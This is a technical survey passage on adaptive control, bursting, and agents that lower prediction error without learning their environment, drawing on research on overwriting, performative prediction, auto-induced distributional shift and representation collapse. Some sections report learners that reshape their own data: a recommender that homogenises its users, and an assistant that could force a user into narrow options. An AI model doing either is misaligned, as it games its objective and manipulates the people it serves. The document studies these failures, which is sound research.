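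This guarantee assumes that the real plant has the same form as the model, and it concerns y and u together. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024), a university lecture from DTU Compute, warns that an experiment can be uninformative even when the input alone is persistently exciting, because the controller may be too simple. In the noisy version of the two-parameter example, u varies constantly, but the experiment is uninformative because u only copies y. The lecture's remedies include a more complex controller or an extra probing signal, though a probing signal disturbs the output that the controller is meant to hold steady.

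Engineers still face this problem in audio equipment, where sound from a loudspeaker returns to the microphone. A filter can estimate the feedback path and cancel it, but *Identifiability Conditions for Acoustic Feedback Cancellation with the Two-Channel Adaptive Feedback Canceller* (2025) notes that the loop makes the loudspeaker signal correlated with the incoming sound, which biases a standard filter's estimate. One solution is to assume a statistical model of the incoming sound and estimate its parameters along with the feedback path.

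### Bursting

Without persistent excitation, a controller can work well for a long time and then suddenly fail. Brian Anderson analysed this behaviour, called bursting, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). While the output is steady, small disturbances can move the parameter estimates in directions that barely affect the prediction error. Eventually the estimates may reach values that make the controller unstable. The output then swings widely, which provides the missing excitation, and the estimates quickly improve. The output settles, and the drift can start again.

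Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives an example in which the model omits part of the plant. The plant follows y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) + 0.9 + u(t), but the model has no constant term and estimates only the factor that multiplies y. The controller is meant to hold the output at 1. It settles with the output exactly at 1, no prediction error, and an estimate of 2.4 instead of 1.5. When the output is 1, the extra 0.9 in the estimate adds the same amount to the prediction as the missing constant would.

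If the target then changes to 2, the next output is 2, as predicted, but the one after that is 1.1. Even with a fixed target, the steady state becomes unstable under the settings in Åström's example if the missing constant is larger than about 0.95. In an unstable case that Åström simulated, the output repeatedly broke away from its target and returned.

Tsakalis simulated bursting in a controller with two adjustable parameters. The plant is

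dy/dt = u + d,

where d is a disturbance that the controller does not observe. The controller applies u = θ₁r + θ₂y, where r is a reference signal, and it wants the output to follow dy/dt = −y + r. The right parameters are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1.

The simulation alternated between two phases. For 85 time units, the reference was small, and the disturbance was −5y, up to a limit of 0.5 in either direction. The disturbance pulled the output towards zero five times as strongly as desired, so the controller learned to push the output away from zero. Its parameters moved close to (1, 4), which produced the desired behaviour while the disturbance was present. For the next 15 time units, the disturbance was absent and the reference was 1. The plant then followed dy/dt = 4y + 1, and its output more than doubled every 0.2 time units, the interval between the controller's updates. Large bursts occurred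 at the start of each phase without the disturbance, and they did not die out over the 500 time units of the simulation.

A weaker disturbance would not have made the bursts much smaller. Tsakalis explains that the same behaviour appears with a smaller reference and a longer quiet phase. For a wide class of estimators, the worst error depends mainly on how far the parameters can move, not on the size of the disturbance. The prediction error during the quiet phase is therefore a poor indicator of how badly the controller may fail.

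### Preventing bursts

Anderson's 1985 paper recommends inputs that contain many frequencies. A reviewer objected that the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich never burst. Tsakalis's result allows such algorithms only if they lack at least one of the properties it assumes, such as converging to the exact parameters whenever the excitation is sufficient.

An estimator with a dead zone ignores errors below a threshold, so it loses this property. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but the peak error rose to almost 2 when the reference was large. Dead zones also don't prevent bursting when the plant's own parameters drift, because the estimator can't detect the drift while the signals are quiet.

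Another method restricts the estimates to parameter values that the data have not ruled out. The first burst was about as large as before, but its data ruled out many of the dangerous values, and later bursts were much smaller. When the simulation began with the undisturbed phase instead, there was no large first burst. The data then ruled out fewer values, and the smaller errors lasted longer.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified, given this and other unexpected instabilities. One lesson he draws is that an identified model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. An adaptive controller can leave that range when it acts on what it has learned.

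### Optimal behaviour without the true model

Engineers want a plant to behave well, so they may not mind if the parameters are wrong. *Optimal Behavior is Easier to Learn than the Truth* (Ortner, 2016) defends a version of this view for reinforcement learning. An agent has several candidate models, each of which sorts possible histories into states. Under one of them, the true model, the environment behaves like a Markov decision process.

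Ortner shows that finding the true model can be impossible. Suppose there are four models and two actions. The first two models differ only in how they classify the history in which the agent begins with the second action. The other two differ only in how they classify the history in which it begins with the first action. The agent can begin only once, so whichever action it chooses, it can never tell apart the two models in one of the pairs.

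A controller with the wrong parameters can still learn to behave optimally. Ortner describes an algorithm called optimistic model selection (OMS), which acts on whichever model predicts the most reward and rejects a model if the rewards fall too far short of the prediction. It will keep using a false model as long as the rewards stay close enough to what the model predicts. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps. An algorithm given the true states from the start has the same rate. Ignoring constant factors, the loss after a million steps is on the order of 1,000, or 0.001 per step.

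Ortner concludes that truth is at least subordinate to criteria such as regret, and compares this to William James's pragmatic theory of truth. The argument is convincing for an agent with a fixed reward, but it does not justify relying on low prediction error. The controller that gave up on the new repair method also had a false model, and it lost reward permanently even though its predictions were accurate. OMS avoids this because it is optimistic about models it has not yet rejected, much like Kumar and Becker's controller. The unidentifiable difference in Ortner's example also concerns a moment that never recurs, so it cannot affect the long-run average reward.

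A change of goal can make a previously harmless mistake matter, as a lower reward for staying did in the lever example. The controller that estimates a = b = 3 returns the output to 0 optimally. If the target changes to 10 while the output is 0, the controller applies an input of 3.3. Its model predicts an output of 10, but the actual output is 3.3, and this single step provides enough data to correct the estimate of b.

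## Agents that make their target easy to predict

A controller with a fixed rule can predict well with the wrong parameters, because it never produces the data that would show they are wrong. An agent can also lower its error by changing what it has to predict. It can act so that the outcome is settled in advance, or it can learn a description of the world that leaves out what is hard to predict. Neither method requires the agent to seek out quiet surroundings, such as a dark room.

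### Overwriting

Suppose a closed cabinet contains four switches, each up or down with equal probability, so their positions hold 4 bits of information. An agent has to predict their positions at the end of the day. It could open the cabinet, read the switches and leave them alone, or it could pull a lever on the outside that turns all four switches down. Its prediction will be perfect either way, but if it pulls the lever without looking, it never learns the original positions.

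Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft from May 2026, calls this use of the lever overwriting. One of the draft's theorems limits how ignorant an agent can be if it predicts perfectly. Let Q be the hidden initial state, V the final state that the agent predicts, and M everything the agent retains in memory. If the agent predicts V perfectly, then

H(Q | M) ≤ H(Q | V),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the initial state that would remain for someone who saw only the final state. In the cabinet, this is the information that the agent's actions erased. The proof is short. If the agent can predict V perfectly, then V can be worked out from M, so M reveals at least as much about Q as V does.

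An agent that reads the switches and leaves them alone erases nothing, so the right-hand side is zero and the agent must know all 4 bits. If it pulls the lever, the final positions are always the same, and the theorem allows up to 4 bits of ignorance. If the lever sets only two of the switches, the theorem allows up to 2 bits.

These figures are upper limits. For example, an agent that reads the switches before pulling the lever still remembers their positions. But Csaky constructs a case that reaches the limit. The agent overwrites its target and remembers only that it did so, which lets it predict perfectly while knowing nothing about the earlier state.

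Csaky names three ways to predict perfectly, which can overlap:

- **Identification:** the final state preserves the initial state, so the agent has to learn it.
- **Overwriting:** the agent's actions lead from many initial states to the same final state.
- **Omission:** the target leaves out some of the differences between initial states. An agent that has to predict only two of the switches can ignore the other two.

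Identifying all four switches takes at least 4 bits of memory. Overwriting them only requires the agent to remember that it pulled the lever, so overwriting is easier for an agent with little memory.

### Inspect or overwrite

Csaky compared several objectives on small problems by calculating exactly which option scores best under each objective. In one problem, the hidden state has 4 bits. Inspecting reveals the state and leaves it unchanged, while overwriting sets it to zero and reveals nothing. Both options give zero prediction error, so a small difference in penalty can decide which one an agent that minimizes prediction error chooses. In the benchmark, the agent overwrites the state and never learns the original 4 bits. When a later task depends on them, it has to guess, and it succeeds 1 time in 16, or 6.2%.

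Csaky's proposed method, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, rewards the agent for reducing a quantity that includes its uncertainty about the hidden state. An agent with this objective inspects, ends up with no uncertainty, and succeeds in 100% of the later tasks.

The benchmark shows that an agent can have low prediction error without knowing its environment, but not how often this happens in practice. If the penalty for inspecting were slightly smaller, the agent that minimizes prediction error would also learn all 4 bits. Bridge-Gap Pursuit does better because its designer specifies in advance which hidden facts matter, and Csaky acknowledges that this choice is a judgment about what the task is for. The method also has an exact model of each problem, which an agent in a larger environment would have to learn.

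In another problem from the same benchmark, the training reward depends on only 2 of the 4 bits. An agent that maximizes this reward learns those two and omits the others, so it succeeds in only 25% of later tasks that need all four.

Csaky also points out that an AI assistant could make a user's answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow set of options, without finding out what the user wants.

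### When overwriting is a use of knowledge

One could object that an agent that pulls the lever knows what the lever does. That counts as knowledge of the environment under the working definition, which concerns what would follow from the agent's actions. A surgeon who sterilizes an instrument needs to know how to sterilize it, but not which bacteria were on it. Much of engineering consists of making outcomes predictable in this way.

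How much an agent has to know depends on the actions available to it. Suppose that instead of the lever, it has four buttons, each of which flips one switch. To be sure of turning a switch down, it then has to know that switch's position, at least when it acts. Csaky proves more generally that to guarantee an outcome, an agent must either have an action that works from every state it considers possible or learn enough about the current state to choose the right action.

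Success with the lever is weaker evidence. An agent that pulls it every day sees all four switches down every day, but it would see the same thing if the lever were disconnected and the switches were always down. It can't use its own record to tell these cases apart unless it sometimes doesn't pull the lever.

Even an agent that fully understands the lever can't know what it would have seen if it had opened the cabinet first. This is harmless if nobody will need the earlier positions, as when a teacher wipes the board after a lesson. But if the switches recorded which of four alarms had gone off, the agent has destroyed information that someone may need.

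### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A forecaster can influence an outcome indirectly if people act on the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In the framework of performative prediction, the data depend on which predictive model is used. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that result from using it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that result from using this one, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

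One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast probability of heads. If the forecaster starts at 0.5, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. After retraining on these results, the forecast is 0.7 and the chance of heads rises to 0.74. The next forecast is 0.74, and so on until both numbers settle at 0.75. This forecast is stable, but a higher one has a lower squared error:

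| Forecast | Chance of heads | Irreducible error | Excess error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

A forecaster scored on total error would do best by forecasting about 7 percentage points too high. The false forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the irreducible error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

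The stable forecast is accurate, but a forecaster that gives it may not know that its forecasts affect the coin. If it always forecasts 75% and sees 75% heads, a coin with a fixed bias would give the same results. The earlier rounds contained evidence of the influence, but a forecaster that retrains only on the latest data discards that evidence. This is much like a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs are correct only about what actually happens.

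Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, and if the data do not change too much when the model changes. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online learning algorithm that, in the long run, does about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

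But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily far from optimal, and that retraining can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk. This happens with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.2 + 0.6f, where f is the forecast probability of heads. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which makes the coin fair. This is the only accurate forecast, but its squared error of 0.25 is the highest that any forecast can produce. If the forecaster instead says that heads is certain, the coin lands heads 80% of the time and the error falls to 0.2. A forecast of certain tails gives the same error.

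### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether learning algorithms exploit this kind of influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. Their main example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

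In a minimal test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is always zero at the next step. Suppose both variances are normally 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both numbers has an average squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second has an average error of about 1.25 after the first step, all of it from the second number.

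Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to zero. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, so it doesn't respond to the later benefit of a worse prediction. Population-based training, which trains many learners at once and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often failed. A learner that had made its own task easier was more likely to be among the best and so to be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements. Both methods used the same error measure, so whether a learner makes its target easier to predict can depend on how it learns as well as on what it is supposed to minimize.

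A second test produced failures even without population-based training. Cooperating lowered the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but raised its next reward by 1. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero so that only the immediate reward counted, which means the agent should have learned not to cooperate. But in three of five runs of Q-learning, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent seldom changed its action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous step too, and Q-learning wrongly attributed the reward from the earlier action to the current one.

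To reduce these failures, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner between several copies of the environment, so that another learner benefited from any change it had made. This method, which they call context swapping, brought failures close to the normal level in both small tests but did not work well in a simulated news service.

In that simulation, users became more interested in topics the system showed them and used the service less if it showed them articles they disliked. Population-based training made the system more accurate sooner, but the users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The system can then predict clicks accurately without having learned to predict what other types of user would read. Some of the change would have happened without population-based training, because the designers built it into the simulation, and population-based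 training increased it only among learners with an accuracy above 60%.

Krueger and colleagues note that such changes are sometimes desirable. If a collision alert works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen. The alert looks wrong judged by the outcome, but it may have been right about what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

### Representation collapse

An agent can also make its target easier to predict without changing the world or its users. Many agents turn each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent representation, and predict the next list instead of the next image, so they don't have to predict irrelevant details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. But these agents usually learn the representation while learning to predict it, which can lead to a failure called representation collapse. For example, if an agent represents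 every image with the same list and always predicts that list, its error is zero even though it has learned nothing about the images.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) explains the problem in terms of irreducible error. An agent's choice of representation determines what it has to predict, and therefore how much of its error is irreducible. For example, if a room contains a lamp that is always on and a coin that someone keeps tossing, a representation that includes the coin has an irreducible error of 1 bit per toss, while one that includes only the lamp has none. We therefore cannot tell from a high loss alone whether the agent predicts badly or predicts as well as possible with the coin in its representation.

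An agent can lower its prediction error without losing any information by shrinking its representation. Suppose an environment has two states and switches between them with probability 0.9 at each step. If the agent represents the states by 1 and −1, its best prediction is −0.8 times the current value, and its average squared error is 0.36. If it uses 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the error falls to 0.0036. If it represents both states by 0, the error is zero, but the agent can no longer tell the states apart.

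### Preventing collapse

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, asked why some agents avoid collapse even though a constant representation minimizes their loss. They found that, to avoid collapse, an agent must treat the target as fixed when it updates its representation, a technique called stop-gradient. Its predictor must also learn faster than the representation, so that the predictor is always close to the best one for the current representation.

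In the two-state example, the average value that follows 1 is −0.8, which is what the best predictor outputs. If the target is fixed, changing the representation can't reduce the error, so the values stay at 1 and −1. If the update can also change the target, it reduces the error by shrinking both values towards zero.

Tang and colleagues prove a general version for linear models that learn in infinitely small steps. Each feature of the representation assigns one number to every state, so it can be written as a vector. Learning does not change the lengths of these vectors or the angles between them, so two features that start out different cannot become the same. A feature can still be uninformative, because one that gives every state the same nonzero value also keeps its length. But if the features start at right angles to one another, at most one of them can be constant.

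The experimenters tested this on 100 randomly generated environments, using two features that started at right angles. Removing stop-gradient or adding noise to the best predictor made the features more similar. Even with stop-gradient and a noise-free best predictor, the features still collapsed somewhat at ordinary learning rates.

The analysis also shows that, when moves between any two states are equally likely in both directions, the learned features tend towards the main patterns in how states follow one another under the agent's policy. In the basic version, this knowledge is entirely on-policy. Practical versions also give the predictor the agent's actions, so it can learn the separate effects of those actions, but only the ones the agent has taken.

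Other methods change the loss. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict representations of future observations without reconstructing the images. One of them, V-JEPA 2, takes its targets from a slowly changing average of its earlier encoders and applies stop-gradient to them (*Sensorimotor World Models*, 2026). *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty that pushes the representations of different images towards a bell-curve distribution with equal spread in all directions. The penalty projects the representations onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve, which those of constant representations do not.

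To find out what the model had learned, Maes and colleagues trained small networks to read physical quantities from its representations. In a block-pushing task, the readings of the agent's position and the block's position and angle correlated at 0.99 or more with the true values. The model's prediction error also rose sharply when they teleported an object, but not significantly when they changed an object's colour. A collapsed model would have had no error in either case, so the high error after teleportation is evidence of knowledge. In the simplest environment, which has two rooms, LeWorldModel planned less successfully than two other JEPA methods, possibly because such uniform images are hard to spread over a large cloud.

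*VPFlow* (2026) shows what can happen without protection against collapse. Its default model learns to predict how valuable future states are for reaching a goal. When the experimenters trained the model to predict its own representations instead, its prediction error was between ten and a hundred million times lower, but its success rate did not improve on any of four datasets. On one, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0%. On another, a cube-moving dataset, the representation collapsed and the success rate fell from 79.2% to zero.

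### What a varied representation can miss

A representation can avoid complete collapse and still omit important information. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested several methods on images of three dots, including a stationary dot and one that moved in response to the agent's actions. The JEPA methods captured only the stationary dot, which is the easiest to predict. A method that learned to infer the agent's action from successive images captured the dot the agent controlled but missed the stationary one. A method that reconstructed the images captured both.

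Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVL-JEPA* that penalties like the one in LeWorldModel cannot detect this kind of loss. The penalties check whether the representations vary enough overall, and a representation can vary because the images differ even if it contains little information about what actions do.

They measured this in the two-room environment by giving a model several possible actions from the same state, then comparing the distances between the predicted results with the distances between the physical results. The rank correlation was only 0.35 for LeWorldModel. It rose to 0.53 for a model that also had to infer the action from the change in its representation and was then trained on slightly noisy images. In the block-pushing task, this model succeeded 81.5% of the time when they added stronger noise to the images, compared with 15.3% for LeWorldModel.

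The main reason for the improvement differed between environments. Qiao and colleagues also measured how well a model's predictions for clean images agreed with its predictions for noisy ones. In the block-pushing task, learning to infer the actions was enough to raise this agreement from 0.81 to 0.97. In the two-room environment, it raised agreement only from 0.89 to 0.90, and training on noisy images then raised it to 0.98.

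A model may keep some features that are hard to predict. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy (2026) gives the example of a traffic light. Its colour may be unpredictable, but it helps predict whether the traffic will stop. In controlled experiments, Levy found that models can represent unpredictable features better when those features help predict others.

Error measured in a model's own representation is still hard to interpret. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) notes that each model's representation has its own scale, so errors aren't comparable between models. It also finds that both planning and one-step prediction are substantially worse where training data are sparse.

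*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) adds that training rewards accurate predictions of what was observed, while a planner must rank untried actions. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest error in predicted cost among the plans it considers. For example, if a model is right about 99 plans but predicts zero cost for a disastrous one, the planner will choose the disastrous plan even though the model's average error may be low.

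Poor planning doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge, though. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a LeWorldModel planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The paper concludes that the model already had the necessary information and that the planner's objective was at fault.

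### Predicting only rewards

An agent can't simplify its target by changing its representation if it has to predict something it did not choose, such as its reward. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns partly by predicting rewards. What researchers informally call the MuZero loss measures how well a model predicts the reward at each step when it starts from an observed state and follows the actions the agent actually took. Jiang shows that a false model can have a lower loss than the true one if the environment is random.

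In the counterexample, the agent's first action always leads to state A or state C with equal probability. It then goes left or right and receives a reward. The false model predicts that the agent will always reach a third state, B:

| State | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The true model predicts a reward by picking state A or C at random. Its pick is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1, so its average loss is 0.5. The false model always predicts 0.5, which is off by 0.5 each time, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the true model averaged over many random picks, it would also predict 0.5, and the two models would tie.

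The false model has a lower loss because it removes the randomness that the agent needs to know about. The best policy is to go left in A and right in C, which always earns 1. The false model predicts that this policy earns 0.5, the same as any other. More data would not help, because the losses of 0.5 and 0.25 are already averages over unlimited data.

In deterministic environments, unlimited data from random actions would expose a false model, but the amount needed can be enormous. Jiang describes an environment in which the final reward is 1 if the last action is left and 0 if it is right. A false model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts a final reward of 100 if the agent goes right at every step. An agent that acts randomly for 20 steps has about a one in a million chance of trying that sequence. Until it does, the false model's reward predictions are perfect, even though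 the agent has often tried both actions in every state. A model trained to predict each next state would need far less data.

The loss may still be suitable in some environments. Jiang notes that a 2023 analysis found it may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost.

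## Tests that separate knowledge from easy prediction

The random-action test reveals that an agent that never presses the lever doesn't know what the lever does, but the lever is so simple that a few presses test everything there is to know about it. In a larger environment, an experimenter has to choose which situations to test and needs a way to tell how far the results apply to others.

### Coverage

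Let e(s, a) be a predictor's error for action a in situation s. It can be squared error or excess log loss, as long as it is never negative. Suppose this pair occurs with probability d(s, a) in training and q(s, a) in the test. The average test error is then

Σ q(s, a) e(s, a) = Σ [q(s, a)/d(s, a)] d(s, a) e(s, a) ≤ C Σ d(s, a) e(s, a),

where C is the largest value of q(s, a)/d(s, a). The test error is therefore at most C times the training error.

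Suppose an agent presses the lever on 1% of steps and stays on the rest, while the lever is pressed on half of the test steps. The ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for pressing and about 0.5 for staying, so C is 50. If the agent's excess error on its own actions is 0.001 bits per step, its excess error in the test is at most 0.05 bits per step. For the agent that never presses, d is zero for pressing and the ratio is infinite, so its training error of zero gives no bound on its test error.

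The lack of a bound is not evidence that the agent is ignorant, because the bound uses only the training error and the two distributions. It ignores anything the agent has learned in other ways, such as from a diagram of the lever. The bound also assumes that learning is turned off and that the training error is a true average, so one lucky press in a million steps would not establish much.

Another practical difficulty is that experimenters observe total error, not excess error. On random actions, the agent that has always stayed averages 0.5 bits per step, and the agent that knows p averages 0.23. An experimenter who does not know p cannot tell how much of the 0.5 is due to chance. But both agents face the same irreducible error in this test, so the 0.27-bit difference must come from a difference in what they know.

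The ratio grows quickly for whole sequences of actions. In Jiang's 20-step example, the ratio is about a million for a test of the one sequence that exposes the false model. A model that predicts one step at a time only needs coverage of single steps.

Coverage can also affect what a model learns. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports an experiment by David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero on a simulated robot arm with two joints. Their model learned from images, and they measured how well its representation recovered the true joint angles, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.95 when the arm positions in the data were evenly spread, but it never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from a goal-seeking policy, because the arm stayed in a narrow range of positions. Narrow coverage may not be the whole explanation, since the theorem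 they were testing also requires the hidden quantities to follow a bell curve, and the policy's data did not.

### A perfect model of one policy's experience

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that predicts what would follow from any actions and one that predicts only what happens under the agent's actual policy. The second kind can be much smaller.

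In their example, a hidden switch is either 0 or 1. One action resets it at random, and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the switch. Suppose each reading is right 80% of the time. One reading of 1 makes the agent 80% sure that the switch is at 1, two make it 94% sure, and three make it 98.5% sure. If the agent can leave the switch alone for any number of steps, its confidence can take infinitely many values, so a full model needs infinitely many states.

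If the agent's policy always resets the switch after at most three readings, only seven levels of confidence can occur, depending on how many more 1s than 0s the agent has read since the last reset. A model with a few states predicts this agent's observations as well as any model could, but it makes no prediction about a fourth reading.

The example shows that a compact model can have no excess error without being a model of the environment, but it doesn't show that trained agents learn the smaller model.

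### The simulation lemma

Agents use models to compare policies, so it matters how much a model's errors affect its estimates of other policies' rewards. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds this effect in environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

As before, let V(π, μ) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the true environment μ, and let V(π, m) be the value that a model m gives it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. Then, for every policy π,

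|V(π, m) − V(π, μ)| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

We can prove this by replacing the true environment with the model one step at a time. Replacing step k changes the next-state probabilities by at most ε. Each next state is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the total value changes by at most γᵏε/(1 − γ). Summing over all steps gives the bound.

With γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.001 can change a policy's value by at most 0.09 out of a maximum of 10. With γ = 0.99, the same ε can change it by up to 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. Small errors matter more when γ is higher because they accumulate over more steps.

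The lemma requires the model to be accurate for every state and action, including those the agent never encounters. A second version replaces ε with the model's discounted average error over the states and actions that π would encounter. By the coverage bound, this average is at most C times the average error in training. If C is 50 in the example with γ = 0.9, the bound on the change in value rises from 0.09 to 4.5, which is nearly half the possible range.

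The same reasoning applies to log loss. Pinsker's inequality implies that an excess error of k bits puts the predicted probabilities off by at most about √(0.35k). The agent that presses on 1% of steps has an excess error of 0.001 bits per step, so its excess error is at most 0.1 bits per press, and its predicted probability of seeing a 1 is within 0.19 of the truth. If the reward for pressing is the observation and γ is 0.9, its estimate for pressing forever is within 1.9 of the true value. The agent that never presses has no such guarantee, and it estimates the value of pressing forever as 5 when it is really 1 or 9.

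These results give conditions under which low error is enough. The error must be low on average, the agent's experience must include every state and action that matters, and predictions must be more accurate when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Persistent excitation is a similar condition for learning a controller's parameters.

### Measuring information gain

One could also directly measure how much an agent has learned by its total information gain, which is its initial uncertainty about the environment minus its current uncertainty. The agent that has always stayed has gained 0 bits, while one that has pressed many times has gained almost 1 bit. Interactivity and the current rate of learning progress do not distinguish these two agents.

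To calculate information gain, one needs a prior and a set of possible environments. A bad choice of either can make the result misleading.

The agent that starts out 99% sure that p is 0.1, when it is really 0.9, has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so by this measure it has almost nothing to learn. If it presses and sees two 1s, its uncertainty rises to 0.99 bits. Its information gain is then negative, although its beliefs have moved towards the truth. An experimenter who knows the true value can avoid this problem by recording the probability that the agent gives to it, which here rises from 1% to 45%.

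The problem is more serious when the set of possible environments leaves out the true one. Suppose p is really 0.5, but the agent considers only 0.1 and 0.9. Before its first press, it considers them equally likely, so it correctly gives 1 a probability of one half. After 100 presses, there is a 92% chance that the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by at least two, which makes the agent more than 98% sure of one of the two wrong values. It has then gained almost the full bit of information, but its excess error has risen from zero to about 0.7 bits per press, so it predicts worse than it did before the first press.

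Information gain also counts every bit equally. In the Curiosity-Critic experiment, the learnable half of the grid had 450 cells, each with a fixed pattern of 200 pixels. An agent would gain up to 90,000 bits by memorizing them all and only 1 bit by learning about the lever, but that 1 bit is more useful to the agent if only the lever affects its reward.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

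The tests so far need access to an agent's predictions or beliefs, but some agents map observations to actions without having either in any explicit form. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an experimenter can still recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices if the agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals.

The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is either a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

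The experimenter gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two options. In the lever example, the agent must either start with "stay", then press ten times and see at most k 1s, or start with "press", then press ten more times and see more than k 1s. The experimenter records the agent's first action and repeats the test for each k from 0 to 10.

If p is 0.9, the chance of at most eight 1s is 26%, and the chance of at most nine is 65%. A competent agent therefore starts with "press" for every k up to 8 and switches to "stay" at 9. If p is 0.1, it switches at 1. In both cases, the experimenter can find p by dividing the switching point by ten, without asking the agent for a prediction.

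Richens and colleagues do this for every transition in an environment. They assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can observe fully and reach from any other, and rules that never change. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the experimenter's estimate, then for an agent that can handle goals of depth n,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal for goals of depth 51. The same bound holds if the agent has only a quarter of the best possible chance of success but can handle goals of depth 201. Long-term competence therefore requires an accurate model even in an agent that often fails. Rare transitions are an exception because the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If the probability is 0.001 and an optimal agent handles depth 51, the bound is about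 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent could be badly wrong about how rare the transition is.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training data, the agent could handle deeper goals and the recovered model became more accurate. At every stage the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average. The training data came from a random policy, so it covered the environment much better than data from repeating a single action would.

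The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that can achieve only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could do better. In the lever example, an agent can choose the right action for such goals without knowing p. Whatever the value of p, it should press if the goal is to see a 1 on the next step and stay if the goal is to see a 0.

The method can also underestimate how accurate an agent's model is. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly will make poor choices, and the experimenter will recover a poor model from them. Richens and colleagues add that their result does not show whether the agent uses the model for planning, or what it knows in a deeper sense.

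### Randomized policies and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, which leaves open whether an agent could avoid learning about its environment by acting at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that it cannot, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that chose between the experimenter's two options by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet the experimenter would learn nothing about the environment from its choices. Below this limit, the estimates of the environment still improve as the goals get deeper, though they are less accurate than for a deterministic agent.

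Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough to recover a model, and extends the theorem to partially observable environments.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well at every goal with a requirement to do well on average. Each goal works like a bet between two options. If the better option succeeds with probability ½ + m, and the other succeeds exactly when it fails, an agent that picks the worse option with probability w loses a fraction

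w × 4m/(1 + 2m)
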